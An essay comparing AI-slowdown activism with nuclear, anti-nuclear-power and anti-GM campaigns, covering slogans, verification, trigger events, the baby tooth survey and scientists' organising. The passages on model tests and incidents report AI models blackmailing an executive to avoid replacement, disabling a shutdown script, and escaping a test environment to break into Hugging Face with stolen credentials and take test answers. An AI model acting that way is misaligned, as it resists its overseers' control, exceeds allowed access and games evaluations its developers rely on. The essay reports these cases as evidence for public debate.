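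The first big test came on 20 October, when Irreplaceable held its "Freeze AI Now" walkout. There were rallies in 50 places, but that doesn't show how many people took part, and the two dozen people outside OpenAI's office were a small crowd for San Francisco. Irreplaceable eventually listed 22 partner organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the environmental group Food & Water Watch. The list leans left and includes no obviously religious body. That matters if Cortright is right about the churches, although Irreplaceable promises in *Our Plan* to bring in faith leaders in 2027.

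Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon had all signed a different demand, a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Signing a petition takes less effort than organising a referendum, but this mix of signatories suggests that support for restraint is politically broader than the walkout's list of partners.

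Irreplaceable overstates the precedent. Its walkout page says that a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", but 1983 was one of the tensest years of the Cold War, and the missile treaty was not signed until 1987. The page also says that people "walked out in 1982", but the rally was on a Saturday, 12 June. A campaigner who repeats this version to a journalist who knows the history is likely to lose credibility.

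Critics have noticed that AI activists are borrowing from the nuclear freeze. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Rothman (2026) discussed a Semafor report of 30 November about a new campaign by a group "seeking to freeze AI development". He called such activists "the most dogmatic opponents of artificial intelligence" and revived Krauthammer's 40-year-old insult about strategic vacuity. Activists still need an answer to it. Forsberg had one because she could say what would stop, who would stop it and how each side would know that the other had stopped.

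### What would be frozen?

"Freeze AI Now" is as easy to chant as the nuclear freeze slogans of 1982, but it has no agreed meaning. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), an invitation to a meeting at MIT, described the walkout's demand as a pause in AI development until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. In its longer-term plan, the group Irreplaceable wants politicians to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" in 2028, with binding regulations in place by 2030. A freeze, a pause and a slowdown are different policies. A town council that endorsed one would not have endorsed the others, so the votes could not be counted together as support for a single demand, as they were in the 1980s.

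Vague words are also easy for opponents to adopt. Irreplaceable's page quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies must improve AI more slowly. The quote is useful publicity, but Amodei did not ask for a freeze. Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) warned campaigners to be wary when the heads of AI companies called for a "pause". Reagan's support for a freeze at some later date is a good reason to heed that warning.

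Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a more precise version of the demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Their international agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. This is close to Forsberg's idea of leaving existing weapons in place, but it would not give some of the people who joined the walkout what they wanted. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A halt to training new models would leave existing data centres running and would not bring back jobs that companies had already cut. A campaign that wants those supporters will have to tell them this or demand more.

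Even a halt to large training runs would not stop AI from improving as a production ban stops a stockpile from growing. Programmers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power and to build better tools around existing models. The limit would therefore have to tighten over time or cover some research as well, and either change would make the demand longer to state.

### Who else has to stop?

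The students who organised the Boston walkouts called for a "national freeze", according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Irreplaceable's plan likewise aims at federal legislation. That is a sensible target for an American group, but it is also the kind of one-sided demand that Forsberg persuaded the peace movement to drop. Anyone who thinks AI could greatly increase a state's power, as Dodge and Hochberg do in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), will see the demand as a request to hand that power to China.

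Adding China to the slogan would be an easy improvement. "The United States and China should both stop" is hardly longer than "Freeze AI Now", and Scher and colleagues already want those two countries to lead the coalition. But Forsberg could tell both sides that they were roughly equal, whereas in AI the United States is ahead. A freeze would lock in its lead, giving China a reason to object. American officials might also object if they think the lead is about to become decisive. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence website, a more modest bargain in which two states let each other monitor their AI progress could appeal to both if neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If a large lead does bring lasting dominance, the country in front has little reason to take part.

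The more vividly campaigners describe the power of superintelligence, the more they may convince a government that it has to build it first. To avoid this, they have to persuade officials that nobody would control superintelligence, so a country would gain nothing by building it first. Nuclear activists had an easier time because almost everyone already believed that both sides would lose a nuclear war.

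### How would anyone check?

Scher and colleagues treat verification as central because the countries involved do not trust one another. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an advocate of the proposal compared verification to the American and Soviet treaties on long-range weapons. One country would agree to decommission a data centre, as it might once have agreed to decommission missiles, and the other would check that it had.

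The comparison works for a data centre that closes. It works less well for one that stays open to run existing models, because from the outside its buildings and electricity use look much like those of a data centre training a new model. Inspectors would need access to the site or monitoring equipment on the hardware to know what the chips were doing. Forsberg's rule that a complete halt is easier to check than a partial one therefore still holds, but few people would accept a complete halt in AI, since it would mean switching off products they use every day.

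AI inspectors would also have less room for error. The Federation of American Scientists could tolerate a little cheating because a few extra warheads made no difference. If a single secret project could produce a superintelligence, a little cheating might matter more than everything the inspectors had verified. How much this weakens the case for a freeze depends on how large the project would have to be. One that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips is hard to hide, but if better methods cut that to a few hundred, inspectors will probably miss it.

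## Showing people a harm they cannot see

A campaign needs people to believe that the technology is dangerous. Opponents of nuclear tests had to convince people of the danger of radiation, which nobody can see or taste. AI activists have a similar difficulty, because a model with dangerous tendencies may look just like a safe one to its users. In the earlier campaigns, people became convinced either because something went badly wrong or because somebody produced evidence that made the danger feel real to them.

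### The Lucky Dragon

The American bomb tested in March 1954 was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Its fallout hit a fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, about 85 miles away and outside the zone that the United States had declared dangerous. By the time the boat reached port two weeks later, the crew (23 men, according to the German broadcaster DW) had burns and were losing their hair. The radio operator later died in hospital.

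Wittner (2012), in *How Japan Learned About*, describes a national panic. One poll found that only 2 percent of Japanese people approved of nuclear testing unconditionally. Some Tokyo housewives started a petition against hydrogen bombs, which they carried in their shopping baskets. Wittner says that 32 million people, about a third of the population, had signed it by 1955. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* gives a lower figure of 20 million by the end of 1955.

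American officials handled the incident badly. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said falsely that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, and in private he called it a "Red spy outfit". The CIA investigated the spying claim and found no evidence for it. But the United States kept testing for more than four years before the moratorium. The alarm about bombs also did not extend to reactors, and from the 1970s Japan built one of the world's largest nuclear power programmes.

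### Three reactor accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but nobody died. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 polls from the following months. Before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants outnumbered those who didn't by 26 percentage points. Afterward the lead fell to one point, recovered to 19 by August, vanished when an official report on the accident came out in the autumn, and was back to 12 the following January. People who already liked nuclear power could point out that the safety systems had worked, while people who disliked it thought everyone had been lucky.

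It is easy to overestimate how much an accident changes public opinion. Most of the rise in opposition to local nuclear plants between 1976 and the weeks after Three Mile Island probably happened before the accident. Gallup found that 45 percent of Americans opposed a plant in their area in 1976, 60 percent just after Three Mile Island and 73 percent just after Chernobyl, as if each accident had added about 15 points. But a Harris poll had already found 56 percent opposed in October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, and another pollster who asked the question shortly after the accident got almost the same result.

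The same polls can help activists choose a demand. Depending on the wording, 67 to 75 percent approved of a moratorium on new plants until the safety questions were answered, but only 15 to 20 percent wanted to close every plant permanently.

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 reduced public support for nuclear power much more than the Three Mile Island accident had. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) measured support in each country as the share of people with an opinion who favoured nuclear power. The median fell by 11 percentage points after Three Mile Island, 33 after Chernobyl and 17 after the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011. Some of the support came back in the following years. Chernobyl also slowed the construction of nuclear plants worldwide, mainly through delays in democracies, according to *The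 Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*.

Reactions to nuclear accidents differed greatly between countries. After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose in Canada, hardly changed in Japan or West Germany, and may have fallen in France, according to Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*. After Fukushima, Germany and Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power. In the United States, support for more nuclear power fell from 47 to 39 percent in a Pew poll reported by Koch (2011) in *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*, but a year later Gallup found no lasting effect.

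Bauer and colleagues think that a country's memory of earlier accidents explains much of this. In the 11 countries with polls from both periods, the publics that turned most sharply against nuclear power after Chernobyl tended to do so again after Fukushima. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Social Change Lab's argument, in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements. When the Japanese reactors failed, Germany already had a decades-old anti-nuclear movement with a demand ready.

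Bauer and colleagues also found that when people were asked after Fukushima how much their views had changed, they overstated the shift compared with polls taken before and after the accident. An AI campaign that wants to know how a future accident changes opinion should start polling now.

### GM crops and other people's disasters

GM crops never caused a disaster like Chernobyl, and nobody had fallen ill from eating them when Europeans turned against them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, 51 to 81 percent in Greece and 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

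This was partly bad luck for the biotechnology companies. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people who ate beef. Ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the first GM soya arrived in the same year, and the same sort of people who had vouched for the beef were vouching for the soya. Then in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Cloning is not genetic modification either, but it made biologists' power over living things front-page news. After these events, newspapers wrote far more about GM food, and their tone became more hostile.

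Activists did not cause either event, but Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth already had people working on GM crops who could tell journalists what to worry about. An AI campaign could likewise benefit from a scandal that has little to do with frontier AI, such as the failure of a government computer system. It would then have to decide how far to encourage people to confuse the two. People who join because of that confusion may leave when an opponent explains the difference.

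### The Baby Tooth Survey

Campaigners against nuclear tests could also show people fallout in their own children. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in the journal Nature that scientists collect baby teeth around the world and measure their radioactivity. A few months later a group in St. Louis, Missouri, began to do so.

The group was the Committee for Nuclear Information. Its founders included Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University, but not all its members were scientists. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, its 185 charter members included 93 women, nine Christian ministers and three rabbis. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the survey, and female volunteers did most of the collecting and cataloguing. St. Louis was a good place for the survey because its milk had the most strontium-90 when the Public Health Service tested milk from five American cities.

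Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance, half of which remains after about 29 years. The explosion throws it high into the atmosphere, and rain brings it down over months and years. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, it passes from soil into grass, then into cows, their milk, and the bones and teeth of children who drink it. Bone constantly renews itself, but the crown of a tooth hardly changes once it has formed, so a front tooth that a seven-year-old lost in 1958 recorded the strontium-90 levels of about 1951.

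Before the St. Louis baby tooth survey, researchers studying human bodies had relied on bones from autopsies. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) describes a secret government programme that gathered more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. The St. Louis survey advertised on children's television and gave every donor a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Some children addressed their letters to the Tooth Fairy. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a public booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, reports that 10,000 teeth arrived in one month of 1960. By 1970 the survey had collected about 320,000.

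The federal government paid for much of the work, partly through a $197,454 grant for the laboratory, even though the results were likely to embarrass the government. Volunteer dentists examined each tooth, and the staff sorted the teeth by type, by the child's date and place of birth, and by whether the mother had breastfed. One tooth was too small to measure accurately, so the laboratory crushed similar teeth together. As a result, no parent ever learned how much strontium-90 was in their own child. One parent wrote to ask for any results on "our children", but the survey could offer only a result for children of the same age in the same city.

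Reiss published the first results in the journal Science in November 1961. The table begins with her two figures, as reported by Alvarez and Mangano. Harold Rosenthal, who ran the tooth laboratory, gave the later figures in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, a unit of radioactivity.

| When the St. Louis children were born | Strontium-90 in their front teeth (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
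|---|---|
| Late 1951 | 0.19 |
| Late 1954 | 0.59 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 and early 1964 | 10.6 |

Rosenthal also found that the level in a front tooth was about 0.63 times the level in the milk, so a child whose milk contained 10 picocuries per gram of calcium would have about 6.3 in the teeth. The results were difficult to dismiss because the government published its own measurements of milk. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) notes that studies in six European countries all found similar results, with sharp rises during the years of testing and sharp falls after the test ban.

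Accounts give very different figures for the rise in strontium-90. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health says that children born in 1958 had over 30 times as much as those born in 1947. Mangano gives a fiftyfold rise from 1950 to 1963, and Alvarez and Mangano also mention a sevenfold rise from 1951 to 1957. Levels before 1950 were close to zero, so the multiple depends heavily on the starting year, and it is safer to quote the measurements themselves.

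The survey did not show that anyone had become ill. The Public Health Service had said that a lifetime of drinking St. Louis milk would expose a person to about a quarter of the safe limit. Many physicists replied that there might be no safe limit, and The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) notes that most experts now accept this. But Rosenthal himself wrote that the health effects of such levels were unknown. Decades later, Mangano's organisation compared teeth from 20 men who had died of cancer with 40 from healthy men, and found more than twice as much strontium-90 in the first group. The sample was tiny, and nobody has repeated the study.

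### How much did the teeth change?

The Appendix overstates the survey's influence in saying that it "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. According to the History News Network, Kennedy was already seeking a test ban. His science adviser did discuss the results with him, and Reiss's son recalls that the president telephoned her at home. But when Kennedy spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" in July 1963, he was announcing that the negotiations had already succeeded.

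The dates rule out some other claims. The Missouri Encyclopedia says the survey probably contributed to President Eisenhower's halt to testing, but the halt began in late 1958 and the survey only started that December. The fifty-fold rise cannot have influenced anyone in 1963 either, because the children born that year had not yet lost any baby teeth. Senators could have seen only the threefold rise in Reiss's paper and any later results that had come out by that summer.

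The case that the survey helped the treaty through the Senate is stronger. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, gave evidence there in August 1963. Commoner thought that letters from parents had won over a chamber full of cold warriors, and that the parents' knowledge had impressed the senators more than their fear had: "they knew how to spell 'strontium 90'". Commoner had organised much of the campaign and had reason to think well of it, but his account is plausible, because a third of a million teeth meant that a great many households had filled in a form about fallout. Other groups could also use the idea without waiting for laboratory results. Hartung, in *Strangelove Days*, describes how Women Strike for Peace posted baby teeth to members of Congress.

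Measurements can calm people as well as alarm them. Switzerland's own milk-tooth programme had stopped collecting teeth for lack of money, but the government revived it after Chernobyl. According to *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth*, the programme reassured the Swiss that the accident had not significantly contaminated their food with strontium-90. A campaign that starts measuring something has to be willing to publish reassuring results too.

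### GM studies that did not hold up

Opponents of GM crops also had laboratory evidence, but much of it was weak. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes were experimental and produced an insecticide found in snowdrops. His institute suspended him within days, which made him a martyr to many campaigners. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the work in 1999 and found that it used too few animals, unsuitable diets and poor statistics, but The Lancet still published part of it.

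In May 1999 a short paper in Nature reported that nearly half of the monarch caterpillars fed leaves dusted with pollen from GM maize died within four days, while none died on leaves with ordinary pollen. The experiment was sound, but it did not establish how much pollen caterpillars encounter in the wild. Several teams studied this in the field and concluded in 2001 that the risk from the main commercial varieties was negligible. By then protesters had dressed as butterflies, and the European Commission had frozen its approval of one type of GM maize.

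In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a paper with photographs of rats with huge tumours. He had fed them GM maize or a common weedkiller for two years. But he used only ten rats of each sex in each group, and that strain often develops tumours in old age whatever it eats. Journalists who wanted to see the paper before publication had to agree not to consult other scientists. The journal retracted the paper the next year because the results were inconclusive, although another journal later republished it. Larger studies paid for by the European Union found no such harm.

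Bad evidence can influence policy. Kenya banned GM imports within weeks of Séralini's paper and kept the ban for ten years. But these studies also made it easy for the industry to portray its critics as enemies of science, and they left the campaign at odds with most scientists on the safety of GM food. A similar conflict would seriously hurt AI activists, because their best witnesses are often AI researchers.

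The tooth survey avoided these problems mostly by claiming less. It correctly reported that children's teeth contained strontium-90 and that the amount was rising, and left people to decide what they thought about it. Pusztai and Séralini claimed to have found the harm itself, which is much harder to prove.

### Films

A film can show an event that has not happened. *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear war in Kansas and Missouri, reached over 100 million Americans in November 1983. Surveys taken before and after the broadcast mostly found that viewers thought about nuclear war more but did not change their minds about what the government should do. Reagan saw the film a month early and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He had already begun to soften his tone by then, so it is hard to say how much the film contributed to that change.

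*Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film made by the Future of Life Institute with Stuart Russell, depicts swarms of tiny drones that recognise and kill people. The campaign against autonomous weapons showed it at the United Nations talks in Geneva, and millions of people watched it online. View counts don't show whether anybody changed their mind, and the talks went on much as before. Critics complained that it exaggerated what such drones could do and how hard they would be to stop. A film has an advantage over a disputed study here because everyone knows it is fiction, but it loses that advantage if campaigners start to cite it as a forecast.

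### Which AI incidents did people notice?

In its June 2025 article, Social Change Lab thought AI had not yet had a trigger event, and suggested that one might be an autonomous weapon going disastrously wrong, a catastrophic decision in a hospital, or sudden mass unemployment.

The incidents that have drawn the most attention since then have been smaller and more personal. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They said that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an uproar after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily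 blocked it, the British regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the feature.

In both cases politicians and companies acted quickly. People could see who the victims were, and there was something specific to fix. But the fixes were parental controls and limits on image editing, and neither slows the training of more capable models. Incidents closer to what PauseAI fears have been harder to interpret. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face divided people much as Three Mile Island had.

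General opinion about AI has not followed the incidents closely. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited was 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025. The only big jump followed the release of ChatGPT, a product launch rather than a harmful incident. Perhaps ChatGPT affected opinion about AI the way Dolly affected opinion about biotechnology. The June 2025 poll came before the Raine case, so it doesn't measure that case's effect.

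The September 2026 warnings from inside the industry brought PauseAI a rush of sign-ups. The warnings look most like a trigger event for the movement itself, although no accident was involved. The sign-ups are a poor guide to public opinion, because the people who signed up may have agreed with the campaign for years.

### What model tests can show

AI activists can also draw evidence from the tests that companies and research groups run on models. Anthropic published one of the best known in June 2025. It gave 16 models, from Anthropic and its competitors, control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was also having an affair. Several models threatened in most of their runs to expose the affair unless the executive backed down, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of its runs.

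The blackmail result is startling and easy to understand. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways out, and said it knew of no such case in real use. In a version of the test that asked Claude to state whether it thought the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The result might understate the danger, since a model that recognises a test may behave better.

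In another test, Palisade Research checked whether models would let someone switch them off. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that in their version of the experiment, the behaviour disappeared once they told the model clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. They suspected that the model was confused about what its users wanted rather than trying to survive.

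Like the monarch butterfly experiment, these tests usefully show that something bad can happen under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions arise outside the laboratory. Entomologists settled the butterfly question by counting pollen grains in fields. The equivalent for AI would be to count how often models deceive or disobey people in ordinary use, and the companies hold most of the records needed.

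A campaigner can still use the tests honestly by making clear that they were tests. "In a test, this model blackmailed someone to avoid being replaced" is accurate, but opponents could easily discredit "AI is blackmailing people to survive." It also helps to say who ran the test, because sceptics may dismiss a company's own result as marketing. A result that an outside group has repeated is more persuasive.

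### What would be AI's baby tooth?

The teeth had three properties that AI campaigners would want in a measurement, and no AI measurement so far has all three. The teeth were personal, because they came from people's own children. Other laboratories could repeat the work. The result was hard to dispute, because it was the amount of a substance that had barely existed in nature before the bomb.

Tests such as Palisade's are repeatable, so a group could run them on every new model and plot the results by release date, much as Reiss plotted hers by date of birth. METR, a research group that tests models, already does something similar for capability. It measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person, and in 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. That trend worries people who fear superintelligence,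 but most others see a chart about programming, and investors see good news. Reiss did not have this problem, because people already agreed that strontium-90 did not belong in a child's mouth.

A more personal approach would be to clone a listener's voice from a few seconds of speech, which takes a minute at a public meeting. This would vividly show people what AI can do, but it is a demonstration rather than a measurement. It is also an argument for a law against fraud.

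Donated chatbot conversations may be the closest equivalent to the donated teeth. Users of the main chatbots can download their own chat histories. Suppose that thousands of families gave some of theirs to a university, which removed the names and counted how often the chatbot had lied about what it had done, ignored a clear instruction or encouraged someone to harm themselves. Comparing the results by model would show whether these behaviours were becoming more or less common. The donors would have a stake in the results, as the tooth donors did, and companies would find it hard to object that the scenarios were artificial.

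This approach has problems. A chat history reveals far more about a person than a tooth does, so the university would need stricter safeguards than a numbered envelope. People who volunteer may be the ones who have had bad experiences, whereas a child with strontium-90 in their teeth was no more likely than any other to lose one. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a given answer was a lie. The count would also provide little direct evidence about the risk of extinction. The tooth survey did not measure cancer either, but scientists had good reasons to link strontium-90 to cancer. The link between everyday disobedience and a catastrophic loss of control is much more contested.

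The St. Louis volunteers were in a hurry because children were losing the teeth from before the hydrogen bomb and the teeth were being thrown away. The volunteers needed them for comparison with later teeth. AI activists face a similar problem, because companies regularly retire old models and outsiders can then no longer test them. Anyone who wants to show in 2030 that AI has become more dangerous will need saved test results from the models of 2026.

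## Organising the scientists who build the technology

Besides the baby tooth survey, scientists helped the campaigns against nuclear weapons by lobbying Congress, signing petitions or meeting Soviet colleagues in private, and some of them had built the bomb. AI researchers have noticed the parallel with their own work. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

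### Inside the bomb project

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues from 1939 to keep their fission research secret because he feared a German bomb. According to a study that Hatz reviewed, he had limited or ambiguous success at best. In July 1945, with the American bomb nearly ready, he drafted a petition asking President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and let it respond before using the weapon. Seventy scientists signed the petition and sent it up the chain of command, but it never reached Truman.

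Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. By his own account, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Neither he nor Leo Szilard delayed the bomb, and secrecy kept both from appealing to the public.

### Civilian control of the atom

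In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a part-time commission sweeping powers over atomic research and let military officers sit on it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a split among the physicists. Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and (with some misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. They feared that soldiers would run their laboratories and that harsh secrecy rules would stop them from talking to one another.

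Most of the activist scientists had worked on the bomb, as Drueding (2004) notes in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some of them talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown, and that the House committee, flooded with their protests, had begun to overhaul the bill. In November they founded what became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which soon opened a headquarters in Washington and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. Scientists in Chicago also started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine where they could argue about policy before other educated readers.

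The atomic scientists' main asset was their understanding of the bomb, which Congress lacked. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a description of them as "awesome creatures". The physicist Edward Condon advised the Senate committee whose chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a rival bill. According to Atomic Archive, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought McMahon's bill was weak on security and gave the military too small a role. Truman signed the bill anyway in August 1946.

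The law that created a civilian atomic commission was probably the clearest success nuclear scientists ever had, because the government's own bill had been heading for quick approval before they intervened. Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, counts it as progress towards arms limitation. That is generous, because the new commission went on making bombs, and the American stockpile grew from about nine in 1946 to about 300 in 1950. The law also contained strict secrecy rules. The scientists won the part that most affected their own working lives, but they didn't get the international control of atomic energy they had also wanted.

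### Pauling's petition

Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the California Institute of Technology, appealed to the public. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. More than 9,000 scientists had signed it, including some in the Soviet Union. The number of scientists who shared the fear of fallout made it hard to dismiss as hysteria.

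But few of the signatories were experts on the effects of radiation, and other scientists disagreed with them. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, debated Pauling on television the following month. Teller thought worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. He also had a stake in the outcome, since he had helped found the Livermore laboratory, which designed many of the bombs. Viewers who could not judge the science could still take that into account. Pauling and Teller disagreed about how many cancers the tests would cause, but also about whether the weapons justified causing any, which was not a scientific question.

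### Talking to the other side

Lobbying in Washington and petitions did little to change minds in Moscow. Twenty-two scientists and other scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. Rotblat helped organise the meeting and the many Pugwash conferences that followed. Participants spoke for themselves, off the record, so they could explore an idea without committing their governments to it.

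One such idea was that if one side built defences against missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through them. American scientists argued this at Pugwash and elsewhere, at a time when many Soviet officials saw no harm in a purely defensive weapon. Soviet scientists took the argument home, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited such defences. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives the treaty as an example of what can be done by an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a policy aim.

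*Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024), a draft paper on disarmament campaigns, credits personal relationships formed at Pugwash with helping the 1963 test ban talks and later influencing Gorbachev's advisers. This is plausible but hard to check, because the meetings were private, many of the accounts come from attendees, and both governments had other reasons to sign, including the cost of missile defences. Soviet scientists could attend only with official permission. American critics called the conferences a propaganda platform for that reason, but the permission also meant that someone in Moscow would probably listen when the delegates came home.

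### Outside critics and doctors

The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of a protest at MIT against the Vietnam War and military research. On 4 March 1969 some of the university's scientists stopped work for a day to discuss how governments were misusing science. The group then specialised in checking official technical claims. In the early 1970s its members challenged the government's assurances about emergency reactor cooling, which led to long public hearings.

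An outside critic has to get its calculations right. In 1984 the group criticised Reagan's missile defence plan and estimated that it would need 2,400 laser satellites. Supporters of the plan found errors, and the group cut its figure to a few hundred. The group still had good arguments against the plan, but the errors gave supporters an easy way to avoid them.

Doctors had a different kind of authority. In 1961 a group in Boston founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), and the next year its members described in the New England Journal of Medicine what a nuclear attack would do to their city. Each surviving doctor would face more than a thousand injured people. Their argument was that medicine could do almost nothing after a nuclear war, so they didn't need to show that one was likely.

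In 1980 one of PSR's founders, the cardiologist Bernard Lown, started International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) with Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist who treated Leonid Brezhnev. In 1982 American and Soviet doctors discussed the effects of nuclear war on Soviet television, reaching an audience that a peace march in New York could not have reached. Reed lists Lown and IPPNW among the influences on Gorbachev's advisers. The partnership also drew criticism when IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, because Chazov had once signed a letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov.

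### What campaigning cost the scientists

In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance, partly because of his old left-wing associations and partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded the names of the people who had helped collect his signatures. He refused because he thought they would suffer if he named them.

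Such cases probably frightened many others into silence, though nobody knows how many. The scientists' organisations gave their members some protection, which a petition can't give the people who sign it. Encyclopedia.com's *Federation of American Scientists* quotes the historian Alice Kimball Smith, who credits FAS with guarding the profession's rights in the dangerous years of the 1950s.

Some scientists thought that their colleagues should not campaign at all. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating Szilard's petition by arguing that scientists had no business using their prestige to influence political decisions. Teller was on bad terms with Oppenheimer by then, so his account may be unfair. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that scientists had no special responsibility for what society did with their discoveries. The objection to campaigning is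 strongest when scientists speak outside their expertise. A physicist who could say how far fallout travels had no special authority on whether the Soviet Union would keep a treaty.

### What AI researchers have signed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading academics signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave respectability to a fear that many people had thought eccentric. But as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, it did not call for any restrictions. Of the heads of AI companies, only Elon Musk had signed the letter two months earlier that asked for a pause, and by October 2025 none had signed the call to ban superintelligence research.

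*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked Washington for a way to slow AI. According to The Next Web, 1,134 AI insiders signed it on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, as well as Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The signatories worried that AI would soon do most AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace of such work. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet, so campaigners would be wrong to cite the letter as support for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,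 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter followed the incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems, and took the answers to their test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved how to control and monitor AI well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

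### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

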